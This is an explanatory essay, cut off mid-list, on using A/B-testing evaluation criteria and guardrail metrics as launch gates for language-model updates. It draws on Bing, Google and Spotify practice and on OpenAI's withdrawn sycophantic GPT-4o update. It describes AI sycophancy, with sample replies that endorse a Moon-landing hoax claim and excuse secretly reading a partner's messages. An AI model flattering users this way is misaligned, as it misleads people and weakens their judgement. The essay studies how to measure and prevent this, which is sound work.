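# Guardrail metrics and overall evaluation criteria from A/B testing as templates for AI launch gates

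## How an A/B test and a model update each reach a launch decision

An A/B test randomly assigns a product's users to the current version or a changed one and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Web companies use these tests to decide which changes to release. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports that the larger companies start testing over 100 new versions every business day. These companies judge a change by an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), the measure they believe drives their long-term goals. They also watch guardrail metrics, which the change need not improve but must not worsen beyond a stated limit.

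Developers of large language models, the systems behind chat products such as ChatGPT, also face launch decisions. They periodically train a deployed model further and must decide whether to release the new version, called a model update. The checks an update must pass before release are its launch gates. A/B testing is an obvious template for these gates because it already has rules for stopping a launch that the main metric favours. The hard case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users when this is not warranted. It is hard because users often like sycophancy and their behaviour affects the metrics.

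### One A/B test from start to finish

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a shorter checkout page sells more. The team starts with a hypothesis that the data could refute, namely that the shorter page raises the share of visitors who buy. *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation*, a guide by Microsoft's experimentation team, says the hypothesis should also be simple. A team with a complex change should break it into parts, each with its own hypothesis.

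The shop's software then randomly assigns half of the visitors to the old page (the control) and the rest to the new one (the treatment), and it shows each visitor the same page on every visit. The assignment has to be random because people who choose the new page differ in other ways from people who choose the old one. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give an example from Microsoft's Office 365, where users who see more error messages and crashes cancel less often. This is because heavy users run into more errors and are also less likely to cancel. A random split balances heavy and light users between the groups, along with every other trait, measured or not. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) notes that this leaves the change as the only explanation for a difference between the groups, apart from random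 noise.

Most of the statistics in an A/B test deals with that noise, and the work begins before the first visitor arrives. The team has to decide how many visitors it needs. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real, and the industry standard is 80%. For that power and the usual 5% threshold of significance, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer give a simple formula for the number of users in each group:

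n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Suppose 3.7% of a shop's visitors buy something and the shop wants to detect a relative gain of 10%, or 0.37 percentage points. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), so the formula gives 41,642 visitors per group. Because δ is squared, detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many visitors.

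Suppose the shop gets 42,000 visitors per group over two full weeks. On the old page 1,554 of them buy (3.70%), and on the new page 1,722 do (4.10%). The estimated treatment effect, the difference between the two averages, is 0.40 percentage points. Its standard error is about 0.13 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.66 points. If the shop ran many such tests, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant. The p-value is about 0.003, which means that if the new page made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about 3 out of 1,000 tests.

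People, including vendors of testing software, often misread the p-value as the probability that the new page makes no difference. Calculating that probability requires knowing how often ideas of this kind work, and most don't. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer list published success rates of 33% at Microsoft and about 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix. If 100 of 1,000 ideas really help, tests with 80% power will find 80 of them. Of the 900 useless ideas, 2.5%, or about 22.5, will look like significant improvements by chance, so about 22% of the declared winners will be false. At 20% power, the tests will find only 20 of the good ideas but produce just as many false positives, so more than half of the winners will be false.

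Low power also inflates the effects a test detects, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach statistical significance. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer analyze a real test in which 3 of 82 visitors converted on one landing page and 12 of 75 on the other. The website that published it reported a lift of 337% with a p-value of 0.009. Kohavi and his coauthors calculated that the test had 3% power to detect a 10% improvement, and none of the tens of thousands of tests they had been involved in had raised conversions by anything close to 337%. Similarly, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised click-through by 55%, but in *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) found minimal to no effect in high-powered tests.

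Once the shop has a trustworthy result, it decides whether to ship. Purchases are up, and if the guardrail metrics hold, everyone gets the new page. Real decisions can be messier. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, of extra links inside advertisements. The OEC was revenue per user, on condition that key engagement metrics did not suffer. Revenue rose, but user metrics and page-loading time got worse, probably because the links took up space. To meet the condition on engagement, Bing offset the extra space by showing fewer ads per query. The feature then brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with a neutral effect on users.

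### One model update from start to finish

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most useful public description of how a model update reaches a launch decision. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update in April of that year. The description starts with training, well before any launch decision.

OpenAI starts with a base model pre-trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses to prompts and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether responses are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.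 The resulting behaviour depends on which signals are used and how they are weighted.

An update of this kind often combines many small adjustments, which OpenAI tests independently before evaluating the combined model for launch. Unlike in the checkout page example, a live test can show that something has gone wrong without showing which adjustment caused it. Adjustments that look fine alone may also cause problems when combined.

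OpenAI then runs offline evaluations, which test the candidate on stored prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat, without live users. It treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. Internal experts also talk to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automated evaluations or A/B tests might miss. Safety evaluations cover areas such as misuse by malicious users and answers to questions about suicide or health. If the candidate still looks good, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users.

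The full release comes last, and it may also be gradual. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 26 October 2026 describe a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, reaching accounts on several paid plans over time. Developers often update models already in service. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to the tone or style of its "Instant" chat models on 10 February, 3 March, 16 March and 28 May 2026, and describe each in a paragraph or two.

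The basis for the decision is less clear than in the shop. OpenAI's 2025 account gives no formula for combining the evaluations, the experts' impressions and the live metrics into one verdict; people weigh them. An update of 29 October 2026 illustrates what they may have to weigh. OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers with less flattering language. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's own safety document showed more factual errors than the version of three weeks earlier on all six metrics measured, though fewer than the August model. The length-adjusted score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. An A/B testing team would ask whether these losses stayed within limits set beforehand.

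### The signals a chat product records

The shop can measure success by purchases, but a chat product has no equally plain sign of success, so its developer relies on indirect measures. OpenAI names three groups of metrics for its small live tests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings apply to single answers and exist only for the answers that users choose to rate. In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

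Return visits can be measured without asking anyone for a rating. OpenAI writes in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it looks at whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that the product is useful. It says it cares less about clicks and time spent, and that it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer in the moment.

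Some of these signals are used to train models as well as to evaluate them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) explains that the company also uses thumbs feedback to teach its models. A designer drew up the checkout page, and the purchases then tested the designer's judgement. In a chat product, user ratings may have shaped the model that is then evaluated with other users' ratings. If those ratings are biased in some direction, the bias affects both the training and the evaluation.

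### What counts as sycophancy

In an example of factual sycophancy, a user writes that the Moon landings were staged and asks what the model thinks of the evidence. The model praises the user's independent thinking and agrees that the official story is flawed. In an example of personal sycophancy, a user who has been secretly reading a partner's messages asks whether this was wrong. The model answers that the user was only protecting themselves and should trust their instincts. The user's question doesn't depend on a checkable fact, but the answer still removes their doubt about their own conduct.

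A popular definition of sycophancy, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces to Sharma and colleagues, covers responses that match a user's beliefs instead of being truthful. That definition fits the Moon landings example better than the messages example. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) therefore does not require a factual error. It defines a response as sycophantic when the response shifts towards a belief, preference or self-image the user has signalled, and this weakens independent judgement or proper correction. A response that is only warm or polite is not sycophantic under this definition.

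*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A user who correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain should get a plain yes, so a developer cannot detect sycophancy by counting how often a model agrees. A person or program has to judge whether the agreement was deserved, and in the case of someone who secretly reads messages, that judgement is partly moral.

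Sycophancy also varies by topic. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people sought personal guidance. According to a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company found it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An average over all traffic could therefore look reassuring even if the rate were high for one topic.

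### The analogy as an argument

The case for building launch gates on the model of A/B testing rests on four premises.

1. Developers can measure what matters about a release. The shop can count purchases. Microsoft's guide mentions a hypothesis that fails here: nobody can confirm or refute the claim that a change improves "branding" without a metric for the brand. For a model update, what matters includes whether users hear that they are mistaken when they are.

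2. The measurement has a known good direction. Other things being equal, the shop wants more purchases. More thumbs-up is good news only if users tend to reward the answers that serve them well.

3. The measurement moves within the test period. Kohavi and Longbotham want an OEC that a company can measure over a short time, for example two weeks, and they call it the hard part to find short-term metrics that predict long-term goals. Somebody who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may need much longer than that to find out whether it was a mistake.

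4. Developers can undo a bad release. A web company can switch a feature off when its key metrics turn negative. OpenAI did something similar in June 2025, when it rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Undoing a release in the full sense would also mean that little lasting harm had happened in the meantime.

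If all four premises hold, a developer can pick an OEC, set guardrails around it and use a live test to decide whether to launch a model update, much as the shop did with its checkout page. Each premise can fail separately, and the failures need different fixes. The developer can run a test longer if it is too short, or add users if it has too little power. Neither change fixes a metric that points the wrong way, because more data only increases confidence in the wrong decision.

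## The overall evaluation criterion and how it can point the wrong way

The online shop could easily choose its criterion, because it wants purchases and can measure them. Most products have no such measure, so the company has to construct one. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, define the OEC as a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective. Statisticians would call it the response or dependent variable. It can be a single metric or a weighted combination of several, and the company uses it to decide whether an idea goes ahead.

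This definition allows bad criteria as well as good ones, so Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) add requirements in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*. A team must be able to compute its metrics and measure them within the test, and the metrics must be sensitive and timely enough to be useful. If the team combines several metrics into an OEC, it should also believe that the OEC causally affects the company's long-term objectives. Meeting these requirements often takes several rounds of revision.

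The word "causally" matters because a criterion has to stay linked to the long-term goal when the company deliberately raises it. In the Office 365 example, more crashes were correlated with fewer cancellations, but the number of crashes would be an absurd OEC because causing more of them would not make anyone stay. The word "believe" matters too, because a two-week test cannot confirm an effect that takes a year to appear.

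### Sensitivity and directionality

*Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Shi, 2016) identifies sensitivity and directionality as two fundamental qualities of a goal metric. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (2023) describes sensitivity as a metric's ability to detect a statistically significant effect. Directionality means that when the metric goes up, the long-term outcome it stands for should go up too.

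Sensitivity varies a lot between metrics. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a two-week test with 100,000 users that can detect a 1% change in one metric but only a 3% change in another. The second metric would need about nine times as many users to detect a 1% change. This matters because teams working on mature products look for small gains. In an interview on Lenny's Podcast, *The ultimate guide to A/B testing* (2023), Kohavi, who used to lead Microsoft's experimentation team, says that hundreds of people at Bing worked on search relevance and aimed to improve their metric by 2% a year. They met that target through gains of 0.1% or 0.2% at a time.

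A team can estimate a metric's sensitivity from past data, but its directionality is harder to establish. One way is to collect old tests whose verdict nobody disputes, such as one where a bug plainly made the product worse, and check which way the metric moved in each. If the metric rose in the test with the bug, it points the wrong way, at least for that kind of change.

A metric that has worked for one kind of change still needs checking for another, as an experiment on Microsoft's MSN home page shows. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) report in *A Dirty Dozen* that a team moved a block of links from near the bottom of the page to a higher position. The block's click-through rate, the share of displays that lead to a click, fell by 40% because clicks rose by 74% while the number of times users saw the block rose by 200%. People usually take such a fall to mean that users find the content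 less relevant, but this change was a good one. Click-through for the whole page stayed flat, and revenue increased. Click-through rate may be a fair guide when a team changes the links themselves but misleading when it changes their position.

### The bug that improved Bing's numbers

The best-known case of a criterion pointing the wrong way comes from Bing. Its executives' two main long-term goals were query share and revenue per search. Then a bug in an experiment made Bing show some users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. At those figures, revenue per query also rose by about 18% (1.30 divided by 1.10), so the bug had advanced both goals.

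Queries rose because people who didn't find an answer searched again. Revenue rose because the ads looked more relevant next to bad results, so people clicked on them more. Kohavi and his coauthors compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere. If Bing had used queries or revenue as its OEC, it would have had a reason to make its search engine worse.

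A second Bing experiment makes the problem with revenue clearer. An engineer tried an idea that had sat in the backlog for months: moving the second line of an advertisement up into its title. Revenue rose by about 12%, which set off an alarm, and the team spent some time looking for a bug that wasn't there. Kohavi said on Lenny's Podcast that the change was worth $100 million and did not significantly hurt the guardrail metrics. If Bing had judged by revenue per user alone, it would have ranked the bug in the first experiment well above this change, one of the best ideas in its history.

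### Why Bing turned to sessions per user

To find a better criterion, Kohavi and his coauthors took one of the executives' goals apart. Query share is the number of distinct queries on Bing in a month, divided by the number on all search engines. Bing can easily count its own queries, so the numerator is the part to work on. It is a product of three terms:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

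A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Each term behaves differently in an A/B test.

The number of users cannot serve as a criterion, because the experiment's design sets it. If Bing splits its users equally, both groups will have about the same number whether the change is good or bad.

Queries per session may rise because users need more attempts to find an answer, and may fall because they find it sooner or because they give up. A lower number is better for Bing only if users complete their task, and Bing had no good way to identify tasks.

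That leaves sessions per user. Satisfied users come back to a search engine more often, so Bing should want this number to rise, and it became a key component of the OEC.

Suppose each group has 1,000 users. Users in the control group average 10 sessions a month with 2.0 queries each, which gives 20,000 queries. In the treatment group, worse results push queries per session up to 2.3, but users come back less often and average only 9.6 sessions. The total is 22,080 queries, an increase of 10.4%. A team that looks only at total queries would see a large success and miss the drop in sessions per user, which shows that people have started to leave.

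Bing's choice of sessions per user gave it a metric that pointed in a better direction but was less sensitive. Kohavi and Longbotham note that detecting a given percentage change in sessions per user takes more users than with other metrics, and that running the test for longer does not increase its power. A longer test collects more data, but it also widens the gap in total sessions between people who search all day and people who search once a week, and this growing spread cancels the benefit of the extra data.

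The choice also assumes that a better experience will bring in more users over time. Kohavi and his coauthors expect this but acknowledge that a controlled experiment cannot measure it. They still want revenue to rise, provided that engagement metrics such as sessions per user do not get worse. Bing applied this condition to the extra links inside advertisements.

### Pricing a harm into the criterion

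Sessions per user was a better metric that replaced a bad one. A company can also keep its original metric and subtract the harm it doesn't measure.

The usual example is Amazon's marketing emails. Suppose a retailer credits each email campaign with the purchases that follow from clicks on it. More emails bring more clicks, so this criterion will nearly always favour sending more of them, until the customers have had enough and unsubscribe. In interview excerpts that Refound's *Ronny Kohavi* collects, Kohavi explains that each unsubscribe has a cost because the company can no longer email that person. He and his colleagues ran a separate study to estimate how much value the company loses each time. A criterion that includes this loss looks like this:

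OEC = (R − s × L) / n

Here R is the revenue from the campaign, s is the number of people who unsubscribe, L is the estimated long-term loss from one unsubscribe, and n is the number of recipients.

Suppose a cautious campaign to 100,000 people brings in $15,000 and causes 100 unsubscribes, while a pushy one to another 100,000 brings in $20,000 and causes 500. The pushy campaign earns more revenue, but if each unsubscribe costs the company $15, it is worth only $12,500 and the cautious one $13,500. The two are equal at $12.50 per unsubscribe (the extra $5,000 divided by the extra 400 unsubscribes). The decision therefore depends on the cost of an unsubscribe, which testing the two campaigns can't measure. If the company guesses $5, its formula will favor the pushy campaign even if the true cost is above $12.50.

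Still, a rough estimate of L is probably better than none, since leaving the harm out amounts to setting L at zero. The method only works for harms that show up in the data. It counts unsubscribes, but irritated customers who stop reading the emails without unsubscribing add nothing to s, so the criterion counts them as satisfied.

### Estimating the long-term effect directly

When people see many poor advertisements, they gradually learn to ignore advertisements, an effect Google's search advertising group calls ads blindness. Good advertisements have the opposite effect, called sightedness. Either change takes months to develop, so a test of ordinary length mostly measures what users do before they have learned anything, and extra advertisements look profitable.

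Running the test for longer isn't enough. After three months the treatment group has learned something, but it also still sees more advertisements than the control group, so the measured difference mixes the learning with the immediate effect of the extra advertisements. That immediate effect shifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system, and even small shifts can be larger than the learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found it basically impossible to remove these shifts by modelling, so they changed the design of the experiment.

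Their first design adds a final period in which both groups see the same version. Since the advertisements are now identical, any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the groups experienced before. But the team learns nothing until the treatment is over, which can take several months.

The second design gives results while the experiment is running. Google identifies users by cookies, small files that mark a browser. One group of cookies sees the new version every day. A second experiment draws a new random set each day from a large pool of cookies that normally see the old version, and shows them the new version for that day only. Both groups see the same advertisements on any given day, but only the first has had weeks to get used to them, so the difference between the groups measures the learning so far.

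Hohnhold and his coauthors followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements in this way. In each case the users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, and curves with a common learning rate fitted the movement reasonably well. In mathematical terms, the change after t days is roughly

C(t) = C∞ × (1 − e^(−kt))

where C∞ is the final change and k is the learning rate. A common rate is useful because it allows a team to estimate the final change from an early reading. If half of the learning takes place in the first 30 days, for example, the final effect will be about twice what the team sees on day 30.

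The group then looked for a quick measurement that would predict the final effect. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the conference paper on the study, reports that blindness and sightedness depend on the quality of the advertisements a user has previously seen or clicked on. Quality here means how relevant the advertisement is and how good a page it leads to. With a model based on these measures, Google could estimate the long-term effect of a change without a long-term study of that change, and the group built an OEC on that basis.

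In response to the results, Google changed the function that decides which advertisements appear and in what order, giving more weight from 2011 to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, this was good for both users and the business.

The group acknowledges that its predictions have limits. Each data point is a study that usually took about three months, so the model has few of them, and several come from similar changes. A model fitted to so little data can look more accurate than it is. The group also found changes to the design of the page much harder to predict than changes to the number or quality of advertisements. Hohnhold and his coauthors argue that the whole effect is not an artefact of studying browsers that keep their cookies for a long time, because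 there is no reason for such an artefact to depend on the quality of the advertisements. This seems a good argument.

The study worked because users notice when an advertisement is bad. They click, land on a useless page and become a little less likely to click next time, so their later behaviour reveals the harm. A longer study can correct a short-term metric for harms of this kind, but it would miss a harm that users never notice or that makes them come back more often.

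### One criterion or several

Bing, Amazon and Google each fixed their criteria by adding something the first version had left out. A company can go further and combine everything it cares about into one number.

The main reason to agree on an overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is that tests often produce mixed results. Kohavi and Longbotham note that an experiment will very often improve one thing an organization cares about, such as revenue, cost, customer satisfaction or loyalty, and hurt another. Without an agreed criterion, people have to argue about the trade-off every time, when they already know which result they would like. With an OEC, the company settles the trade-off once, in advance. It might decide that a 1% loss in sessions per user is as bad as a 5% loss in revenue. A feature that raises revenue by 2% and lowers sessions per user by 0.5% then fails, because the lost sessions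 count as a 2.5% loss in revenue.

Agreeing on the criterion before the experiment also keeps a team from mistaking chance results for success. Dmitriev and colleagues write that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment. If a team looks at 200 metrics for a change that does nothing, about 5 will look like significant improvements by chance, so a team that chooses its measure of success afterwards can nearly always find one that seems to have improved.

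Netflix combined metrics in this way for its messaging. *The Lifecycle of Developing Overall Evaluation Criterion in AB Testing* (2022) describes an OEC that combines several key metrics into one criterion aligned with the organization's long-term success, and gives companies four steps for designing their own.

In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), of Spotify's experimentation team, object that a good OEC usually takes prolonged research and strong agreement within the organization, and that a large company may be too diverse for a single one. If the OEC is a complicated function of many outcomes, the people running a test may learn that the score rose by 0.3% without understanding what happened to the users. They also object that an OEC usually omits the metrics that should not get worse and the checks on whether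 the test itself is valid.

One of their examples shows why omissions matter. A team wants people to play more minutes of music, and it also tracks podcast minutes to check that music isn't simply displacing podcasts. If the OEC were total minutes, a gain of 5 minutes of music and a loss of 4 minutes of podcasts would count as a success. Neither music minutes nor podcast minutes would reveal a rise in the share of users whose app crashes, which the Spotify team tracks separately.

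On Lenny's Podcast, Kohavi describes a similar case at Microsoft. A team improved the program that indexes files in Windows, and its offline tests showed better relevance. The live experiment confirmed this but also showed that the new program drained laptop batteries. The team could not have caught this by reweighting its relevance metrics, because nobody had thought of the battery.

Weighted sums and separate limits are more similar than they look. Bing's criterion for advertisements, revenue on condition that engagement holds up, is partly a set of limits. Spotify's decision rule, which combines separate tests for success and guardrail metrics, still requires somebody to decide how much loss to tolerate. The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat large harms. In a weighted sum, enough revenue can make up for any number of unsubscribes, while a limit rules out that exchange. A weighted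 sum seems reasonable for a loss of podcast minutes, but it plainly isn't for a model that answers questions about suicide badly.

### What the criterion for a general chatbot would be

Bing's decomposition carries over to a chat product almost word for word:

messages per month = users per month × conversations per user × messages per conversation

Messages per conversation is even more ambiguous than queries per session. The same high message count may come from a programmer working steadily through a difficult problem, a student who has rephrased the same question six times because the answers make no sense, or somebody who asks every night whether a friend is angry with them. The programmer got a lot of value, the student was confused, and the third user may be growing dependent on the model.

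Conversations per user corresponds to the metric Bing chose, and OpenAI's interest in whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly follows the same reasoning. This reasoning is sound for a search engine because people usually want an answer, can tell whether they got one, and can switch to a competitor if they didn't. But people also come to a chatbot for company, reassurance and help with decisions. The person who worries about the friend returns every night, and this would count as a success under the metric.

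| An increase in | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per conversation | The user is working through a long task | The answers are confusing, or the user keeps seeking reassurance |
| Conversations per user | The product is useful | The user no longer decides things alone |
| Conversations that end after one answer | The answer settled the question | The user gave up |
| Thumbs-up ratings | The answers are better | The answers are more flattering |

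The last row depends on whether users reward flattery, and there is separate evidence that they do. If so, ratings cannot resolve the ambiguity in the other rows.

Pricing, one of the two repairs, would be hard to apply to unwarranted agreement because it requires counting events and assigning a cost to each. An unwarranted agreement produces no click, so the developer would first need a reliable way to recognize one, and then an estimate of the harm to the user. That harm ranges from none, if the subject is a poem, to great, if it is a decision to stop taking medication. An average cost would be far too low for the cases that matter most.

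Google's designs are more promising. A developer could give one group of users a more agreeable model for three months while another group keeps the current one, then give both groups the same model and compare them. If the first group now asked for reassurance more often, or checked fewer answers, that would be evidence of a learned habit. But somebody would still have to decide whether the habit is harmful, whereas Google only had to look at whether people clicked. Frequent updates are another obstacle. OpenAI changes the style of its "Instant" models so often that a three-month study of the February 2026 change would have run through the next two. The developer would therefore also need Google's last step, a model that predicts the long-term effect from quick measurements. Google's predictions were weakest for changes in how the product presents itself, and a change in a chatbot's tone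 looks more like that kind of change than like an extra advertisement.

Kohavi and his coauthors write that they would optimize tasks per user if they could identify tasks, and this is a better starting point. A language model can read a conversation and estimate what the user was trying to do, which Bing could not do in 2012. For programming, a developer could then count the tasks that end with working code. Advice about a relationship has no such test, and a satisfied user may have heard only what they hoped to hear. A general chatbot probably needs different criteria for different uses, as the Spotify team would expect of a diverse business. Where the risk of sycophancy is greatest, the criterion has to include a judgement by someone other than the user.

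A developer can start testing any proposed criterion as Bing's bug made possible, by checking which way it moves on a change known to be bad. OpenAI has at least one release that it regards as a mistake, the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. If a candidate OEC would have gone up during that release, it points the wrong way for changes of that kind.

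## Guardrail metrics and the rules that let them stop a launch

Every overall evaluation criterion (OEC) leaves something out, such as the effect on laptop batteries in Microsoft's test of its indexing program. Companies therefore give guardrail metrics some power to stop a launch that improves the OEC. A company sets that power in advance by deciding how large a loss it will tolerate, and whether a launch needs proof that the loss is smaller than that or only a lack of proof that there is a loss.

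### Which metrics count as guardrails

Only a handful of the hundreds of metrics that Microsoft's teams compute for a test decide whether the change ships. Dmitriev and colleagues sort the metrics into four classes by what the team uses them for:

- Data quality metrics show whether the test itself worked. One of them checks for sample ratio mismatch, a split of users that differs from the planned one by more than chance allows.
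- OEC metrics show whether the change succeeded.
- Guardrail metrics are no clear sign of success, but the team does not want to harm them significantly.
- Local feature and diagnostic metrics cover single parts of the product, such as the click-through rate of one link, and help to explain why the OEC moved or failed to move.

Page-loading time is a typical guardrail on Bing and MSN. Almost any new feature slows the page a little, for example because it adds code the browser has to fetch. Microsoft accepts small slowdowns but generally not large ones. So a guardrail needs a limit on how much the metric can worsen, because a ban on any worsening would stop nearly every new feature.

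Diagnostic metrics are a poor basis for blocking a launch. On a search results page, a team can easily raise clicks on one element at the expense of the others, but raising clicks on the whole page is hard. If Bing made every element's click-through rate a guardrail, it would have to reject any change that moved clicks from one link to a better one.

The same metric can have different roles in different tests. Revenue is a natural success metric for a new kind of advertisement, but it often serves as a guardrail in tests that aren't about revenue, according to *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, part of Spotify's material for a testing platform it offers to other businesses. Spotify also lists crash rates, delays, and how often people contact customer support or uninstall the app as common guardrails.

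Spotify's four classes of metrics resemble Microsoft's, except that Spotify has no diagnostic class and splits guardrails into two classes. Schultzberg and colleagues call a metric a guardrail only if the test has to prove that any loss stays within a stated limit. If the test only checks for signs of a loss, they call the metric a deterioration metric. The other two classes, success metrics and quality metrics, correspond to Microsoft's OEC and data quality metrics.

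A metric can belong to more than one of Spotify's classes, and the company also checks every success and guardrail metric for deterioration. This separate check is needed because a test for improvement gives the same result, "no significant improvement", whether a change did nothing or did damage.

The other metric classes also help a team decide whether to believe a guardrail. Dmitriev and his coauthors describe a test on MSN of a one-line code change that made links open in a new browser tab instead of the same one. The home page's average loading time rose by 8.32%, although nothing had become slower. Users with the old version returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly because the browser had kept a copy. With the new version, the home page stayed open in its old tab, so the average no longer included these quick reloads. A 7.8% drop in page loads pointed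 to this explanation. If MSN had let the guardrail stop the launch automatically, it would have rejected the change because of a slowdown that no user experienced.

### A veto compared with a weighted score

Suppose a company tracks two metrics and combines them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3:

score = 0.7 × (change in metric A) + 0.3 × (change in metric B)

A new feature raises A by 3% and lowers B by 5%. Its score is 2.1 − 1.5 = +0.6, so it ships. If B is instead a guardrail with a margin of 1%, the feature fails because the 5% loss exceeds the margin.

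With the weighted score, the 3% gain in A would offset a loss of up to 7% in B, and a 10% gain would offset a loss of up to 23%. The guardrail does not allow a 5% loss in B, however large the gain in A.

For small losses, the weighted score is stricter than the guardrail. If a feature raises A by 0.1% and lowers B by 0.9%, its score is 0.07 − 0.27 = −0.2 and the company rejects it. The guardrail allows this loss if the test is precise enough to show that B fell by less than 1%.

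The small losses that this leniency permits add up when a company launches many changes. Rydberg (2026) warns of this in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, and gives the example of a 0.2% fall in a metric that nobody was watching. Fifty launches that each lowered the metric by 0.2% would together lower it by about 9.5%, even though each one stayed far inside a 1% margin. To catch the combined loss, the company would have to keep a running total as well as watching the metric in every test, or compare its product with a version that had received none of the fifty changes.

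A margin also needs to be labeled as absolute or relative. In an example from Spotify's guide, a 1% margin on the crash rate means a rise of no more than 1 percentage point. If 0.5% of users experience a crash, this margin would let the rate triple to 1.5%, while a relative margin of 1% would let it rise only to 0.505%.

### Two burdens of proof

A company usually has only a noisy estimate of a change's effect on a guardrail metric, so it needs a rule for what happens when the data are inconclusive.

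Let δ be the true change in a metric for which higher is better, and let m be the margin, the largest loss the company will accept. The two common tests start from opposite assumptions:

- A deterioration test assumes that δ ≥ 0, meaning no harm, and raises an alarm only if the data contradict this.
- A non-inferiority test assumes that δ ≤ −m, meaning a loss at least as large as the margin, and passes the change only if the data contradict this.

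A team can read both results from one confidence interval, which is the 90% interval for one-sided tests at the 5% level. The deterioration test raises an alarm if the whole interval lies below zero. The non-inferiority test passes the change if the whole interval lies above −m. If the interval runs from −6% to +5% and the margin is 1%, the deterioration test raises no alarm, but the non-inferiority test blocks the launch.

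Suppose an online shop uses visits per user as a guardrail with a margin of 1%. One of its proposed changes is harmless, while another will cost it 2% of visits. With 1,000 users per group, the standard error of the estimated change is 4 percentage points. With 100,000 users per group, it is 0.4 points. The chances that each change passes are then:

| Users per group | True effect on visits | Passes the deterioration test | Passes the non-inferiority test |
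|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 95% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2% loss | 87% | 3% |
| 100,000 | None | 95% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 2% loss | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

In the large test, both rules stop the harmful change almost every time. The small test provides very little information, so the deterioration test passes nearly everything and the non-inferiority test blocks nearly everything.

The choice of test also affects how many users a team has reason to include. A team that wants to launch has no reason to enlarge a deterioration test, because more users can only increase the chance of finding harm. With a non-inferiority test, the same team needs enough users to rule the harm out. OpenAI's live test before a model update involves only a small number of users, so it matters a lot which of these tests the company uses to judge the results.

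Schultzberg and his coauthors acknowledge that, strictly speaking, a deterioration test that finds no harm is not evidence that the metric is unharmed. They use such tests anyway because a non-inferiority test requires someone to choose a margin for every metric, which is hard for people without statistical training. A deterioration test needs no margin and still catches major damage. Spotify recommends that teams new to guardrails start with deterioration tests, because inexperienced teams tend to set margins so tight that they block good features or so loose that they miss real harm.

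If the margin is loose, a change can pass the non-inferiority test and still fail the deterioration test. Suppose the margin is 5% and a large test gives an interval from −2.7% to −1.3%. The data rule out a loss of 5%, but they also show that the metric has worsened. Spotify runs both tests on its guardrails partly so that the deterioration test can alert the team to a real loss that an overly generous margin would have let through.

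### Spotify's rule and its error rates

Spotify's experimentation team studied how the company's experimenters used their metrics, and formalized the practice as a decision rule when it built the first version of its platform's decision engine in early 2020. As Schultzberg and colleagues state it, a team should ship a change if and only if:

1. at least one success metric has significantly improved;
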